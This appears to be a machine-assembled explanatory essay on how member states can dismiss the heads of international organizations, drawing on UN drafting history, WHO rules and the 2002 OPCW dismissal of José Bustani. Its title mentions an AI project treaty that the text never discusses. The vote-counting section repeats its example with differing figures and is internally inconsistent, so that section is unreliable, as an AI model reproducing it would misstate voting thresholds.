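# Removing the head of an international organization, and the clause an AI project treaty would need

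## What does it mean to remove the head of an international organization?

The Secretary-General is the chief administrative officer of the United Nations (UN). Under Article 97 of the UN Charter, the organization's 1945 founding treaty, the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General "upon the recommendation of the Security Council". All 193 member states sit in the General Assembly, and fifteen of them sit in the Security Council. The Charter contains no procedure for dismissing a Secretary-General. If one took bribes or refused to carry out the Assembly's decisions, the members would have to work out whether and how they could end the appointment.

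States create most international organizations through a founding treaty or charter and put a chief official in charge of the staff. The official's title varies (secretary-general, director-general, president, director), and "executive head" covers all of them. Founding treaties nearly always include rules for how members choose the head but seldom for how they can remove one, so "removal" can mean anything from a formal vote of dismissal to a quiet refusal to grant a second term.

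### Who appoints the head

An international organization usually has a plenary body, in which every member state has a seat. A smaller executive council of member states, sometimes called a board, supervises the work between plenary sessions. The executive head runs the secretariat, which is made up of the permanent staff.

Usually the council proposes a candidate and the plenary body appoints the head. Under an article of the constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, the Executive Board nominates the Director-General and the World Health Assembly, the WHO's plenary body, makes the appointment on terms it decides. The Assembly's *Contract of the Director-General* (2022), which it approved for Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, is based on that article and sets a five-year term, from August 2022 to August 2027.

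At the UN, the Security Council proposes candidates for Secretary-General, and five of its members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can each veto a candidate. The Charter doesn't set a length of term. The General Assembly set one in a resolution, *Terms of Appointment of the Secretary-General* (January 1946), which gave the first Secretary-General five years with the possibility of five more and left the Assembly and the Council free to change the term later. The resolution also applies the same rules to a renewal as to a first appointment, so any of the five can veto a Secretary-General's second term.

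The process has since become more elaborate. For the 2026 selection, member states nominated candidates, who had to submit a vision statement and disclose their campaign financing, according to the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*. The Council then takes secret straw polls in which each member marks each candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". A formal recommendation needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto, and the Assembly has never rejected one, according to The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026).

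In 2026 the process for appointing a UN secretary-general stalled. Ten straw polls had produced no successor to António Guterres by early December, with his term due to end on the 31st, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general as Dec. 31 deadline* (2026). The Charter has no rule for a vacancy. Daniel Safran-Hon, a former UN official quoted in The Straits Times, compared the prospect to a supertanker whose captain has died. He said the first officer can do a good deal, but nobody can make senior appointments or do the budget. Dismissing a secretary-general would leave the same vacancy with less notice than the end of a term does, and members who agree that a head must go may still disagree about who comes next.

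### Independence, and what it costs

Most founding treaties require the head to be independent, and Article 100 of the UN Charter is the standard example. It forbids the Secretary-General and the staff to ask for or accept orders from a government or anyone else outside the organization. They must also avoid any action that might reflect on their position as officials "responsible only to the Organization". Each member, in turn, undertakes to respect the "exclusively international character" of these officials' responsibilities and "not to seek to influence them in the discharge of their responsibilities".

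New Secretaries-General take an oath to the same effect. Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, swore in 1946 to act "with the interests of the United Nations only in view" and to take no orders from governments, according to *Article 97*, the UN's record of practice under that article of its Charter.

The head is still accountable to the organization's governing bodies. Under Article 98, the Secretary-General performs the functions that the General Assembly, the Security Council and two other councils assign. The Secretary-General must therefore carry out a task that the Assembly assigns by resolution, but must disregard the same demand from a single government. The problem is that the Assembly consists of governments. The same states that may not pressure the head individually act together to appoint the head and, if anyone can, to dismiss the head.

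If the members cannot dismiss the head, one who steals or becomes too ill to work can stay in control of the staff and the money until the term ends. If a bare majority can dismiss the head at any time for any reason, any lawful decision that annoys enough governments, such as an unwelcome inspection report or a refusal to hire a minister's relative, becomes a possible ground for dismissal. Governments would then not need to give the instructions that Article 100 forbids, because the head would know beforehand which decisions risked dismissal.

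Chesterman and Franck (2006), in *Resolving the Contradictions of the Office*, trace the problem to the Charter, which makes the Secretary-General both an important independent force and a mere servant of the political organs. Their main advice to Secretaries-General is to say "no" far more often, for instance to diplomats who want jobs for unsuitable compatriots and to the Security Council when it assigns a task without the resources to do it. They acknowledge that this has consequences. Dag Hammarskjöld, Lie's successor, defied Soviet intimidation. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, who held the office in the 1990s, left after one term, which Chesterman and Franck suggest was perhaps a consequence of his independence.

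In their view, the expectation of a second term makes a Secretary-General vulnerable during the first. They propose that candidates renounce reappointment before taking office, possibly in exchange for a term longer than five years. That would remove one source of pressure on the Secretary-General. But a longer term would leave members stuck with a bad choice for longer, so the missing dismissal procedure would matter more than it does now.

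In 2025, after six years of mostly closed debate, the WHO's members approved their first procedure for investigating misconduct allegations against a Director-General, as Health Policy Watch reported in *WHA Approves First-Ever Procedure for Investigating a WHO Director General*. The WHO's internal oversight office first decides whether an allegation deserves further analysis. If it does, an outside investigator conducts a preliminary review, and an expert oversight committee checks whether the review followed due procedure. The officers of the Executive Board can then recommend that the Board stop the case before a full investigation if they have "grave concerns" about the review and the committee's recommendation.

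Health Policy Watch found two weak points in the procedure. The internal oversight office works under the Director-General, so a case against the head cannot begin unless the head's own subordinates recommend it. The Board, made up of governments with political interests, can later stop the case. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Eastern Mediterranean members, said the Board and the Assembly should manage such matters. Poland's delegate, speaking for the European Union's members and ten other states, wanted an independent body to investigate, but one that the Board would select. Japan's delegate supported the procedure and warned against politicization. These positions are hard to reconcile fully because a body independent of the head needs another source of authority, and the governments are the obvious one.

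### Five ways to lose the office

Removal for cause is dismissal before the end of the term that is lawful only on stated grounds, such as serious misconduct. Somebody has to establish that the grounds exist, which takes time and usually some kind of investigation. This requirement gives a defence to a head who has merely made enemies, but the strength of that defence depends on how the grounds are worded. "Serious misconduct" refers to something the head did, whereas "the interests of the organization" leaves nearly everything to the members' judgment.

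Removal at will needs only a decision of the competent organ. No one has to state or prove a ground, much as a parliament in many countries can bring down a government because it no longer wants that government. The process is quick and members do not have to establish any facts, but the head's only protection is the number of votes required.

Suspension bars the head from performing the duties of the office while a decision on removal is pending. The head keeps the title, and normally the salary, while someone else does the work. Without suspension, a head under investigation continues to supervise the witnesses and control the files.

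Nonrenewal means that the members let a fixed term end without reappointing the head. The head has served the full term and loses only the chance of another. This is the easiest route for the members because they need no grounds or hearing, and at the UN a single permanent member of the Security Council can block reappointment. But it works only when the term is ending.

Even this simple form has caused a legal dispute. In 1950, as Lie's first term was ending, the Security Council could not agree on a recommendation. The General Assembly voted 46 to 5, with 8 abstentions, to keep him in office for three more years. Opponents, including the Soviet Union, argued that the extension was in effect a reappointment and so needed the Council's recommendation. Supporters replied that the power to appoint included the power to modify the tenure. By that reasoning the Assembly might also be able to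 shorten a term, though the 1950 debate was only about lengthening one.

Lie's case also illustrates resignation under pressure, in which the head gives up the office because staying has become pointless or painful. According to the United Nations' record of the 1950 debate, some delegates said their governments would treat the extension as invalid and would not recognize him as Secretary-General. Lie submitted his resignation at the Assembly's seventh session, before the three-year extension ended, and the Assembly accepted it when it took up Hammarskjöld's appointment in 1953. The resignation was formally voluntary, but a Secretary-General has much less reason to stay when a permanent member of the Security Council will not deal with him. Members can create such pressure in several ways, including a no-confidence vote, which declares that they no longer trust the head and may or may not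 legally end the appointment.

### An office and a job

An executive head holds a political office, which the members confer by a vote, and is also an employee with a salary and a contract. For example, the contract that the World Health Assembly approved for the Director-General in 2022 includes ordinary employment terms. It sets annual pay at $259,553 before the organization's internal staff levy, applies the Staff Regulations "in so far as they may be applicable", and requires six months' notice of resignation.

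The contract also allows the Assembly to terminate it for "reasons of exceptional gravity likely to prejudice the interests of the Organization". The Board has to propose this, the Assembly has to hear the Director-General, and the notice period is at least six months. This is removal for cause, but the clause is in an employment contract that the members approve anew for each appointment, so a later Assembly could change it without amending the treaty. If the reasons really are of exceptional gravity, six months is a long time for the person to remain in charge, and the contract has no suspension clause, although the Staff Regulations might supply one.

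Disputes over the contract go to an administrative tribunal, a court that hears employment cases between international organizations and their officials. José Bustani, dismissed in 2002 as head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, brought such a case, which the ILO Administrative Tribunal decided in *Judgment No. 2232*. *Casenote*, a legal commentary on that judgment, describes the chief officer's position as having a "dual aspect", because the head is an employee and also something more.

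When members vote a head out, whether that person still holds the office is a separate question from whether the organization has broken a contract and owes money. The head can be out of office for good while the organization pays compensation for the unserved part of the term. People who think of the head mainly as an office-holder will find it strange that an employment court should review a decision of the member states, while those who think of the head mainly as an employee won't see why a vote should exempt the employer from its own contract.

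### Counting the votes

A removal rule also has to set how many votes are enough, and treaties use similar-sounding phrases for different thresholds. Suppose an organization has ten members, and on a motion to remove its director, five vote in favor, two vote against, two abstain, and one is absent.

Suppose an organization has ten members, and five vote to remove the director, two vote against, and three abstain or are absent. A simple majority of members present and voting means more than half of the votes cast for or against. That takes four of the seven votes, so the director is removed. A two-thirds majority of members present and voting takes five of the seven, so the director is still removed. An absolute majority means more than half of all members, whether or not they vote. That takes six votes, so the director stays. Two-thirds of all members would take seven.

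If all ten vote, and they split six to four, the order changes:

| Rule | Five for, two against, two abstaining, one absent | Six for, four against |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of members present and voting | Removed (4 needed) | Removed (6 needed) |
| Two-thirds of members present and voting | Removed (5 needed) | Stays (7 needed) |
| Absolute majority | Stays (6 needed) | Removed (6 needed) |
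| Two-thirds of all members | Stays (7 needed) | Stays (7 needed) |

So a rule requiring two-thirds of members present and voting protects the director better than an absolute majority only when few enough members sit out the vote. Under an absolute majority, abstaining has the same effect as voting to keep the director, while a present-and-voting rule does not count abstentions.

In 1946 the UN General Assembly chose to appoint the Secretary-General by a simple majority of members present and voting, unless it decides to require two-thirds. The Security Council also has a part in the appointment, and any permanent member can veto a candidate, however many members are in favor. If dismissal needed the Council's consent in the same way, a single permanent member could keep a Secretary-General in office. In the invented organization, the director would survive under every rule in the table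 if one of the two members opposing removal held a veto.

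## Why do most founding treaties say nothing about dismissal?

Like most founding treaties, the UN Charter has no rule for dismissing the organization's head. The table lists seven well-known founding treaties by date, including those of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the UN's education and culture agency UNESCO, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

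| Treaty and article | Who appoints the executive head | Term and renewal in the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| ILO Constitution (1919), Article 8 | Governing Body | None |
| UN Charter (1945), Article 97 | General Assembly, on the Security Council's recommendation | None |
| FAO Constitution (1945), Article VII | Conference | Four years, renewable once |
| UNESCO Constitution (1945), Article VI | General Conference, on the Executive Board's nomination | Four years, renewable once |
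| WHO Constitution (1946), Article 31 | Health Assembly, on the Executive Board's nomination | None; the Assembly decides the terms |
| IAEA Statute (1956), Article VII | Board of Governors, with the General Conference's approval | Four years; no rule on renewal |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), Article VIII | Conference of the States Parties, on the Executive Council's recommendation | Four years, renewable once |

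None of the seven treaties has a rule on dismissing the head. The FAO's comes closest, because it has a procedure for replacing a director-general when the office falls vacant early, but it does not say whether members can dismiss one. Members of the FAO and UNESCO later amended those organizations' constitutions to cut the head's term from six years to four, but did not add a dismissal rule.

No one seems to have published a count of removal clauses across many organizations, so the claim that "most" treaties lack one rests on readings of texts like these seven. All seven come from the UN or its close relatives, whose drafters borrowed from one another, so the sample is also narrow. The development banks have removal clauses, and that contrast is some of the best evidence about why the others don't.

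Drafters may have left dismissal out of a treaty because they expected a later document to cover it. The WHO's constitution lets the Health Assembly decide the Director-General's terms of appointment, and the Assembly put a termination clause in the contract. This explanation is plausible for the WHO but weak for the UN, where the General Assembly set the Secretary-General's terms in 1946 and also left out dismissal.

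### The drafting of the Secretary-General's tenure

The drafting record is most useful for the UN. In 1944 Britain, China, the Soviet Union and the United States drew up proposals for the new organization at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington, and the next year they sponsored the San Francisco conference, which turned the proposals into the Charter. On 6 June 1945 the British government told the House of Commons that the four powers had proposed a three-year term for the Secretary-General, with the possibility of re-election (Hansard, 1945). The General Assembly would elect the Secretary-General and four deputies on the Security Council's recommendation. The conference was still discussing this. The Charter that delegates signed twenty days later sets no term and provides for no deputies.

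In 1950, the Assembly debated whether to keep Trygve Lie in office without a new recommendation from the Council. According to the United Nations record of the debate, some delegates argued that the San Francisco conference had left a term of office out of the Charter so that a veto could not prevent a Secretary-General's re-election. Under a three-year term, a permanent member that had turned against a Secretary-General could have used its veto within three years.

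Those delegates wanted to extend Lie's term without the Council, so this history helped their case. The United States took the same side in the debate, but the State Department's *Appointment of the Secretary-General*, a confidential 1950 briefing for the American delegation, concluded from the record that reappointment was clearly supposed to need a substantive decision of the Council. A permanent member can veto such a decision. Both accounts could be right if the conference wanted a veto on renewal but did not want the question to come up every three years. Neither account mentions ending a term early.

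After the San Francisco conference, a Preparatory Commission drafted the United Nations' first working rules. Its 1945 report recommended a five-year renewable term for the Secretary-General, and the General Assembly approved the recommendation on 24 January 1946, eight days before it appointed Lie. The report's paragraphs on tenure cover length, renewal, majorities and secret ballots. They also advise governments not to offer a retiring Secretary-General a post in which confidential information could embarrass other members, but they include no provision for a Secretary-General who ought to leave before the term ends.

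The Commission did think about dismissal in general, because the same report contains draft rules for dismissing everyone else in the Secretariat. The penalties for misconduct or unsatisfactory work range from an oral warning to summary dismissal. The Secretary-General can suspend an official if a charge of serious misconduct looks well founded and the official's presence during the investigation would harm the service. An accused official can answer in writing. This is removal for cause, with suspension and something like a hearing, and adapting it for the head would not have taken much work.

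But under the draft rules only the Secretary-General or an authorized deputy could order a discharge, and the Secretary-General had no superior within the Secretariat. Only governments could have applied the rules to the Secretary-General, and they would have had to decide which organ would judge the case and whether the veto applied. The Commission worked out both points for appointment and renewal, but its report gives no reason for not doing the same for dismissal.

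### Independence as the reason

Perhaps the drafters left out dismissal to protect the head from pressure by governments. They certainly cared about independence, and they had the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, to learn from. On 14 June 1945, during the San Francisco conference, a member of the House of Lords praised the League's Secretariat for achieving "almost complete impartiality" (Hansard, 1945). The League's first secretary-general, Eric Drummond, was in the chamber as Lord Perth, and the Preparatory Commission relied heavily on his idea of an international civil service.

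The League's experience also gave a reason to include a dismissal rule. Joseph Avenol, Drummond's successor, resigned in 1940 after other officials and governments came to suspect him of wanting to accommodate Germany and Vichy France. Someone drafting a charter in 1945 could have cited Drummond in favor of secure tenure and Avenol in favor of a way to remove a disloyal head. But the omission predates the League's experience, since neither the League's Covenant nor the ILO's constitution of 1919 had a dismissal rule.

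A stronger objection is that leaving out a dismissal clause is an odd way to protect an official. The Statute of the International Court of Justice, which is part of the Charter and was approved at the same conference, lets the Court dismiss a judge only if all the other judges agree that the judge no longer fulfils the required conditions. That is about as much protection as a dismissal rule can give. The Charter has no such clause for the Secretary-General, whose protection therefore depends on whether members read the gap as a bar on dismissal or as permission for it.

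Still, governments did link secure tenure with independence. In 1950 the US State Department compared two ways of keeping Lie in office if the Council stayed deadlocked. The Assembly could extend his term by at least two years or let him continue until a successor was ready. Officials preferred the extension because they did not expect a head serving from day to day to act boldly.

That is also an argument against removal at will, since a head whom members can dismiss at any time also serves from day to day. The American interest was also political. Lie had strongly supported UN action in Korea, which the briefing listed in his favor and which had drawn intense Soviet criticism. There is therefore documentary evidence that one government valued security of tenure for the sake of independence, but it is an inference that drafters omitted dismissal for this reason.

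### The end of the term as the check

The drafters may have thought a dismissal clause was unnecessary because a fixed term already lets members replace a head when the term ends. The 1945 proposal for a three-year term fits this idea fairly well. The four sponsors asked for a short term with re-election, as great powers would if they wanted regular control over the office. The Preparatory Commission instead recommended a five-year term, which gave them the same control less often.

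In 1946 the General Assembly promised Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, a retirement allowance of half his net salary, but only if he completed his term, according to the United Nations record. Leaving early for any reason could cost him the allowance.

A fixed term lets members wait out a mediocre head, but they can hardly wait four years to be rid of one who steals. The drafters of the Court's Statute gave judges nine-year terms and still wrote a dismissal rule, so they evidently thought a fixed term was not enough. Three of the seven treaties in the table set no term at all, so those organizations had no such check until their members created one in another instrument.

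### Things nobody thought of

The drafters may also have failed to think about it. The US State Department said in its 1950 briefing that the Assembly had apparently not considered, in 1946, that the Council might be unable to agree on any candidate. Because five governments held vetoes, that problem was much more likely than a corrupt Secretary-General, and it arose the first time it could.

The UN also neglected other ways a term can end early. According to Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws, in the online update to their handbook on Security Council procedure, the UN had never formally addressed an unforeseen interruption of a Secretary-General's term until an Assembly resolution of September 2025. Dag Hammarskjöld died in office in 1961, and the Council recommended U Thant to serve out his term. For the next 64 years members had that precedent but no general rule.

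Under the 2025 resolution, the Secretary-General's executive office notifies the Assembly and the Council of an interruption, and both bodies meet without delay to start an expedited selection. It sets out how to fill a vacancy but has no procedure for dismissal.

UN members took this long to write a rule for a Secretary-General's death, which is certain to happen eventually, so they may simply have neglected to write one for dismissal. Neglect fits the UN record better than most other explanations. It fits the Chemical Weapons Convention less well, because that treaty's drafters had nearly fifty years of UN practice to look at.

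### Whether the power to appoint includes the power to dismiss

Lawyers in many countries would regard a separate dismissal clause as unnecessary, because they assume that whoever can appoint an official can also dismiss them unless the law provides otherwise. India's General Clauses Act of 1897, for example, includes this rule. A delegate with that training might have thought Article 97 didn't need a dismissal clause.

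The closest thing to this in the UN record is the argument about the power to appoint that supporters of extending Lie's term made in 1950, five years after San Francisco. According to the record, one doubtful delegate thought the Assembly could change its rules on the length of the term but could not apply the change retroactively to an existing appointment. If that is right, the Assembly can't remove a sitting Secretary-General by shortening the term.

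Later practice also moved away from the idea that the Assembly could decide tenure alone. In 1966 U Thant, Hammarskjöld's successor, did not want a second term but agreed to stay a few extra weeks, until the Assembly's session ended. According to the United Nations record, the Council recommended even this short extension before the Assembly approved it. Thant later accepted a full second term, which also went through both bodies.

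Since 1976 the Council has also included the exact dates of the term in its recommendation. Sievers and Daws argue that this prevents a repeat of 1950, when the Assembly could claim to be relying on the Council's original, undated recommendation of Lie. They describe appointment as a "dual key" process in which neither body can act without the other.

It is easy to infer a power to dismiss from the power to appoint at the ILO, where one body appoints the head. It is much harder at the UN, where two bodies do, because someone has to decide whether dismissal needs both. Drafters who relied on this inference would have had the most reason to spell it out where two bodies share the appointment, but the Charter does not state it. What members can lawfully do under a treaty with no dismissal rule is a separate question from what its drafters assumed.

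### What the great powers stood to gain

The permanent members could each block an unwelcome candidate and, later, a second term. Chesterman and Franck call the apparent design flaws of the office "far from accidental" and argue that the selection process is geared towards choosing the weakest candidate over the strongest. On their account, giving the Council the choice meant giving it to the five permanent members. They were writing about appointment, but it may follow that governments which can choose a weak head do not worry much about dismissing one.

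A veto over appointment does not help a state that objects to the head later, as Lie's case shows. The Soviet Union voted for him in 1946, when the Security Council recommended him unanimously, but four years later its delegates were refusing to recognize an extension of his term.

It is hard to see what dismissal clause the Soviet Union, or any other permanent member, would have wanted in 1945. If dismissal had followed the same route as appointment, with a Council recommendation and then an Assembly vote, the United States would have vetoed Trygve Lie's removal, so the clause would have been useless to the Soviet Union. If the Assembly could have acted alone, each permanent member would have risked losing a Secretary-General it liked to a majority it didn't control. Only the United States could usually command a majority at that time, and it had no guarantee that this would last.

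No drafting record supports this argument, and it applies only to the UN. No government has a veto in the World Health Assembly or the FAO Conference, yet the WHO and FAO constitutions have no dismissal rule either.

### Reluctance to discuss failure

The founders of an organization may not want to spend their time negotiating how to deal with a disgraced leader. The timing in 1946 makes this believable. The UN General Assembly adopted its resolution on the Secretary-General's terms of appointment that January, about a week before it appointed the first one, when it would have been awkward to discuss misconduct such as embezzlement. The resolution's first paragraph calls for terms that would enable "a man of eminence and high attainment" to accept the post and keep it.

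Nobody seems to have recorded embarrassment as a reason for leaving out dismissal, though perhaps nobody would if it were the reason. But the UN's founders were willing to write rules for other kinds of failure. They wrote a rule on dismissing judges and an article on expelling a member state, which was a far more embarrassing subject for governments to discuss. Many of the same governments had also agreed, at the Bretton Woods conference in 1944, on a way to dismiss the heads of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund.

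### What delegation theory predicts

Political scientists explain choices like these with delegation theory, in which a principal gives a task to an agent who will know more about the work and may have different aims. Here the member states are the principal and the executive head is the agent. Principals can limit the resulting risks by monitoring the agent, controlling the budget, or keeping the power to dismiss, all of which an ordinary employer would want.

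But states sometimes gain by giving up some control. A report that a country has no chemical weapons is useful because readers believe that its author could have written the opposite and kept the job. If one government or a small group could have dismissed the author, rivals would discount the report, and the states that paid for the inspection would have wasted their money. Mediation between two hostile states also requires an agent who is visibly outside states' control. Some writers call such an agent a trustee.

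A power of dismissal reduces the risk that a head will act against the members' wishes, but it also makes the head's judgments less believable to anyone who distrusts the members. The theory predicts removal at will where a head who defied the members would do them serious harm and outside belief in the head's neutrality matters little. It predicts either no power of dismissal or removal for cause under a strict test where neutrality is most of what the organization has to offer.

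Dismissal should also matter less to members who can control the head in other ways, such as by limiting the head's money and information. Chesterman and Franck describe how the Secretary-General has to defer to an Assembly committee even on minor decisions about staff and money, and how members have resisted giving the office its own analysts. In 2006 the UN division covering the Middle East, Iraq, Iran, Central Asia, Kashmir, North Korea and other places had fourteen permanent professional staff, almost none of whom spoke Arabic, Farsi or Korean.

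### Banks and agencies

The founding articles of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund let the executive directors remove the head at will. The Inter-American and Asian development banks, founded later, also let members remove the president. The UN Charter has no such clause. At first sight, this contrast is what delegation theory predicts, since a bad bank president could lose a lot of the members' money, while the Secretary-General mediates between enemies.

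It fits less well on a closer look. Credibility matters to banks too, since borrowers and bondholders need to believe that loans depend on economics rather than political friendships. The World Bank's articles forbid it to let a member's political character influence its decisions, and its staff owe their duty entirely to the Bank. Someone who knew only this could have used delegation theory to predict that the Bank's president would be hard to dismiss. In national politics, central banks are the standard example of an institution that governments put outside their own control to make it credible.

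The UN agencies' treaties are also more alike than the theory predicts. Neutrality matters much more for a nuclear inspectorate than for an agency that collects crop statistics, so the IAEA and the FAO should have different dismissal rules, but neither treaty has one. The IAEA's Statute even places its Director General under the authority and control of the Board of Governors, the opposite of what one would expect for a trustee.

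Voting power explains the contrast better. At the World Bank, votes depend largely on shares, so the biggest contributors have the most say over whether the president stays. In most UN agencies each state has one vote, so a dismissal clause would let a majority that pays a small part of the budget remove the head. The governments with the most influence over the drafting therefore had reason to want a clause at the banks but little reason to want one at the agencies.

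The International Fund for Agricultural Development, which was founded in the 1970s and finances projects for poor farmers, is a UN agency, but it lends money and allocates votes partly by contribution. Its founding agreement has a clause for removing its president. That counts against the idea that other UN agencies lack such clauses merely because their drafters copied one another.

These cases do not show whether the money or the votes made the difference, because the Fund and the banks all lend on a large scale and use weighted votes. Separating the two would take an organization that lends on a large scale with equal votes, or one that does neutral inspection with weighted votes, and good examples are scarce. The regional banks also took much of their structure from the World Bank, so finding the same kind of clause in each of them is weaker evidence than if each had chosen it independently.

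If the voting explanation is right, large contributors to a one-state-one-vote organization leave out a dismissal clause because they expect not to control its use, and they should support dismissal whenever they can assemble a majority. The United States assembled one in 2002, when it led the campaign to dismiss José Bustani from the OPCW under a treaty with no dismissal clause.

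## Can members dismiss a head when the treaty is silent?

When a treaty has no rule on dismissing the head, lawyers can read the silence as allowing members to do so or as barring it. The Conference of the States Parties, the body in which all OPCW members sit, had appointed José Bustani as the organization's head on the Executive Council's recommendation. In 2002 the United States argued that the members could dismiss him, but the OPCW's own legal adviser argued that they could not.

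### An implied power or a fixed term

The case for an implied power of dismissal can rest on necessity, as well as on the presumption that whoever appoints an official can also dismiss them. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that an international organization has powers its treaty does not list if they are essential to its duties. The power to dismiss a head could meet that test, since an organization may not be able to work under a head whom its members no longer trust.

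The American draft decision on Bustani, which members received in the OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (19 April 2002), relied on a paragraph of the Convention that lets the Conference take decisions on any matter within the treaty's scope, including the powers and functions of the secretariat. This argument is too broad. If the Conference can decide anything within the treaty's scope, it could presumably also appoint a director-general without the Council's recommendation, and the specific rules in the same article would have little effect.

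The opposite view is that members cannot end a four-year term early. The legal adviser took this position in a March 2002 opinion, which Bustani forwarded to all members in the OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (21 April 2002). The Convention forbids the Director-General to act on any government's instructions, forbids governments to try to influence him, and gives him the immunities he needs to work independently. According to the opinion, these protections apply throughout the term, and no provision allows for ending it early. The Conference could have declined to renew Bustani's appointment in 2000 but did not. His letter of appointment let him resign, and the adviser stressed that the organization had no matching right to end the appointment.

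The opinion is little more than a page long, and its reasoning has a gap. A rule against instructions from a government does not obviously protect the head from dismissal by the Conference, since the Convention makes the Director-General responsible to the Conference and the Council. The opinion also makes no exception for misconduct, so under it a director-general who took bribes could stay until the term ended. Bustani himself took a more moderate position, later telling the ILO Administrative Tribunal that the drafters had not meant a director-general to be removable "absent a criminal or quasi-criminal offence". The legal adviser worked in the secretariat that Bustani ran, which doesn't make the opinion wrong but gave Bustani's opponents a reason to discount it.

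### The campaign against Bustani

Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first Director-General in May 1997. In 2000, a year before it had to, the Conference renewed his appointment by acclamation for a second term ending in May 2005. The OPCW later claimed that some members already had doubts about his management and had agreed only because there was no other candidate. Bustani replied that a year would have been long enough to find one.

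In January 2002, American officials asked Brazil to recall the OPCW's Director-General, as though he were a Brazilian employee, according to letters he published in *Note by the Director-General* (17 April 2002). Brazil refused. On 28 February they asked him directly to resign, and he refused, saying that the Convention forbids the Director-General to take instructions from a government.

In March, the United States circulated a list of about thirty complaints, including financial mismanagement, low staff morale and ill-considered initiatives, as Disarmament Diplomacy reported in *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002). Bustani said auditors had found no mismanagement, and he blamed the financial trouble on small budgets and late payments, including by the United States, which was responsible for 22% of the budget. The initiatives included his attempt to bring Iraq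 into the Convention, which he said both the UN Security Council and the Conference had authorized.

His supporters suspected that Washington really objected to his contacts with Iraq and his insistence on inspecting every country in the same way. An unnamed American official called the Iraq theory "silly". Trevor Findlay, who ran a research centre on treaty verification in London, thought the American campaign was "ham fisted" but also that the OPCW's management and transparency needed a lot of improvement.

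Bustani also alleged that the United States had threatened not to pay its contribution unless he left. In a speech that the Acronym Institute reprinted in *Statements to CWC Special Session, April 21* (2002), he said the year's contribution was 12 million euros, half of which the United States had already paid. He asked members whether the other six million was too high a price for the organization's independence. The tribunal later recorded the alleged threat among his arguments but made no finding on it.

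### Two votes

In March 2002 the United States put a no-confidence motion to the Executive Council, calling on Bustani to resign by the end of the month. Seventeen members voted for it, five voted against and eighteen abstained. The motion failed because matters of substance require the votes of two-thirds of all 41 Council members, or 28.

The no-confidence motion against Bustani failed, but more than three times as many members voted for it as against it. The State Department said this showed that he could no longer lead, and Disarmament Diplomacy reported the motion as carried. Passing it would not have removed him, because it only invited him to resign. Neither the Convention nor the Council's rules mention no-confidence motions.

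The United States then won the support of a third of the members, enough to call a special session of the Conference. The draft decision gave one ground, "lack of confidence in the present Director-General", and would end his appointment immediately. Before voting, members had to spend 24 hours looking for a consensus (OPCW 2002). Donald Mahley, the American ambassador, told the Conference that Bustani's failings were well known and that he did not intend to give more detail about particular instances. Some delegates reportedly booed him. Bustani told the delegates that no international organization had ever dismissed its head during a term.

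On 22 April the Conference dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. According to the OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002), Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia voted against. France abstained, and most of America's other European allies voted to dismiss him.

The Conference needed only two-thirds of members present and voting to dismiss Bustani. On 2 April he warned foreign ministers that a government that wanted him to stay would have to vote against the motion, because abstaining would make it easier to pass. A week later his own assistant still said that a dismissal needed two-thirds of the entire membership.

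Thirteen other states attended the session but do not appear in the roll call, probably because they owed too much in unpaid contributions to vote. Some governments reportedly paid their arrears in the days or hours before the vote. Brazilian newspapers alleged that the United States had offered to pay the arrears of some of its supporters, which the State Department denied.

The OPCW's rules required an estimate of the cost of dismissing Bustani. He declined to provide one, pointing out that the OPCW's statutes had no method for calculating it and that he would be working out his own payment. Three ambassadors, from Algeria, France and Sri Lanka, made the estimate instead and arrived at 217,335.12 euros. Two days after the vote, the Conference's chairman publicly thanked Bustani and said that the OPCW had become one of the foremost disarmament organizations under his leadership, although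 members had just dismissed him for putting it in jeopardy.

The deputy director-general took over the secretariat. The Conference asked the Council to recommend a successor in time for an appointment by 10 June, but the Council didn't agree on one until 16 July. Rogelio Pfirter took office nine days later. Under the OPCW's *Terms of Appointment of the Director-General* (2002), he could resign with six months' notice, but the Conference again gave itself no right to dismiss him.

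### Why an employment court heard the case

Bustani took the OPCW to the ILO Administrative Tribunal, which hears staff disputes for other organizations as well as the ILO. According to Tatsuya Abe's *ブスターニ事件* ("The Bustani Case", 2003), it was the tribunal's first case on whether members had lawfully dismissed an organization's head. Abe was an alternate delegate to the OPCW for Japan, which had co-sponsored the dismissal, but he wrote in a personal capacity.

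Much of Judgment 2232, which the tribunal delivered in July 2003, deals with the OPCW's argument that the tribunal had no jurisdiction. The tribunal's statute covers "officials" of the organizations that accept its jurisdiction, but the OPCW's acceptance and its staff regulations refer to "staff members", who are subject to the Director-General's authority. The OPCW argued that nobody is subject to his own authority, so Bustani could not be a staff member. It added that UNESCO had decided in 1999 to write a clause into its director-general's contract sending disputes to the tribunal, and that the OPCW had no such clause.

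The tribunal thought that the head of the secretariat was obviously an official, and the foremost one. It also counted him as a staff member, because his terms of appointment gave him benefits under the staff regulations and because the Convention's rule against taking instructions applies to "the Director-General, the inspectors and the other members of the staff". It concluded from this wording that he was an international civil servant like his subordinates. UNESCO's clause had removed a possible doubt there, but the tribunal didn't accept that every organization without such a clause had excluded what the clause provided for.

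The OPCW also argued that staff could appeal only against administrative decisions, and that a vote of all its member states was a political one. The tribunal had once refused to review a resolution of the International Telecommunication Union's plenary conference, but it held that this precedent did not apply. Ending one civil servant's appointment early is an administrative decision, it reasoned, even if the reasons are political. An individual decision that may breach someone's contract is open to review whichever organ takes it.

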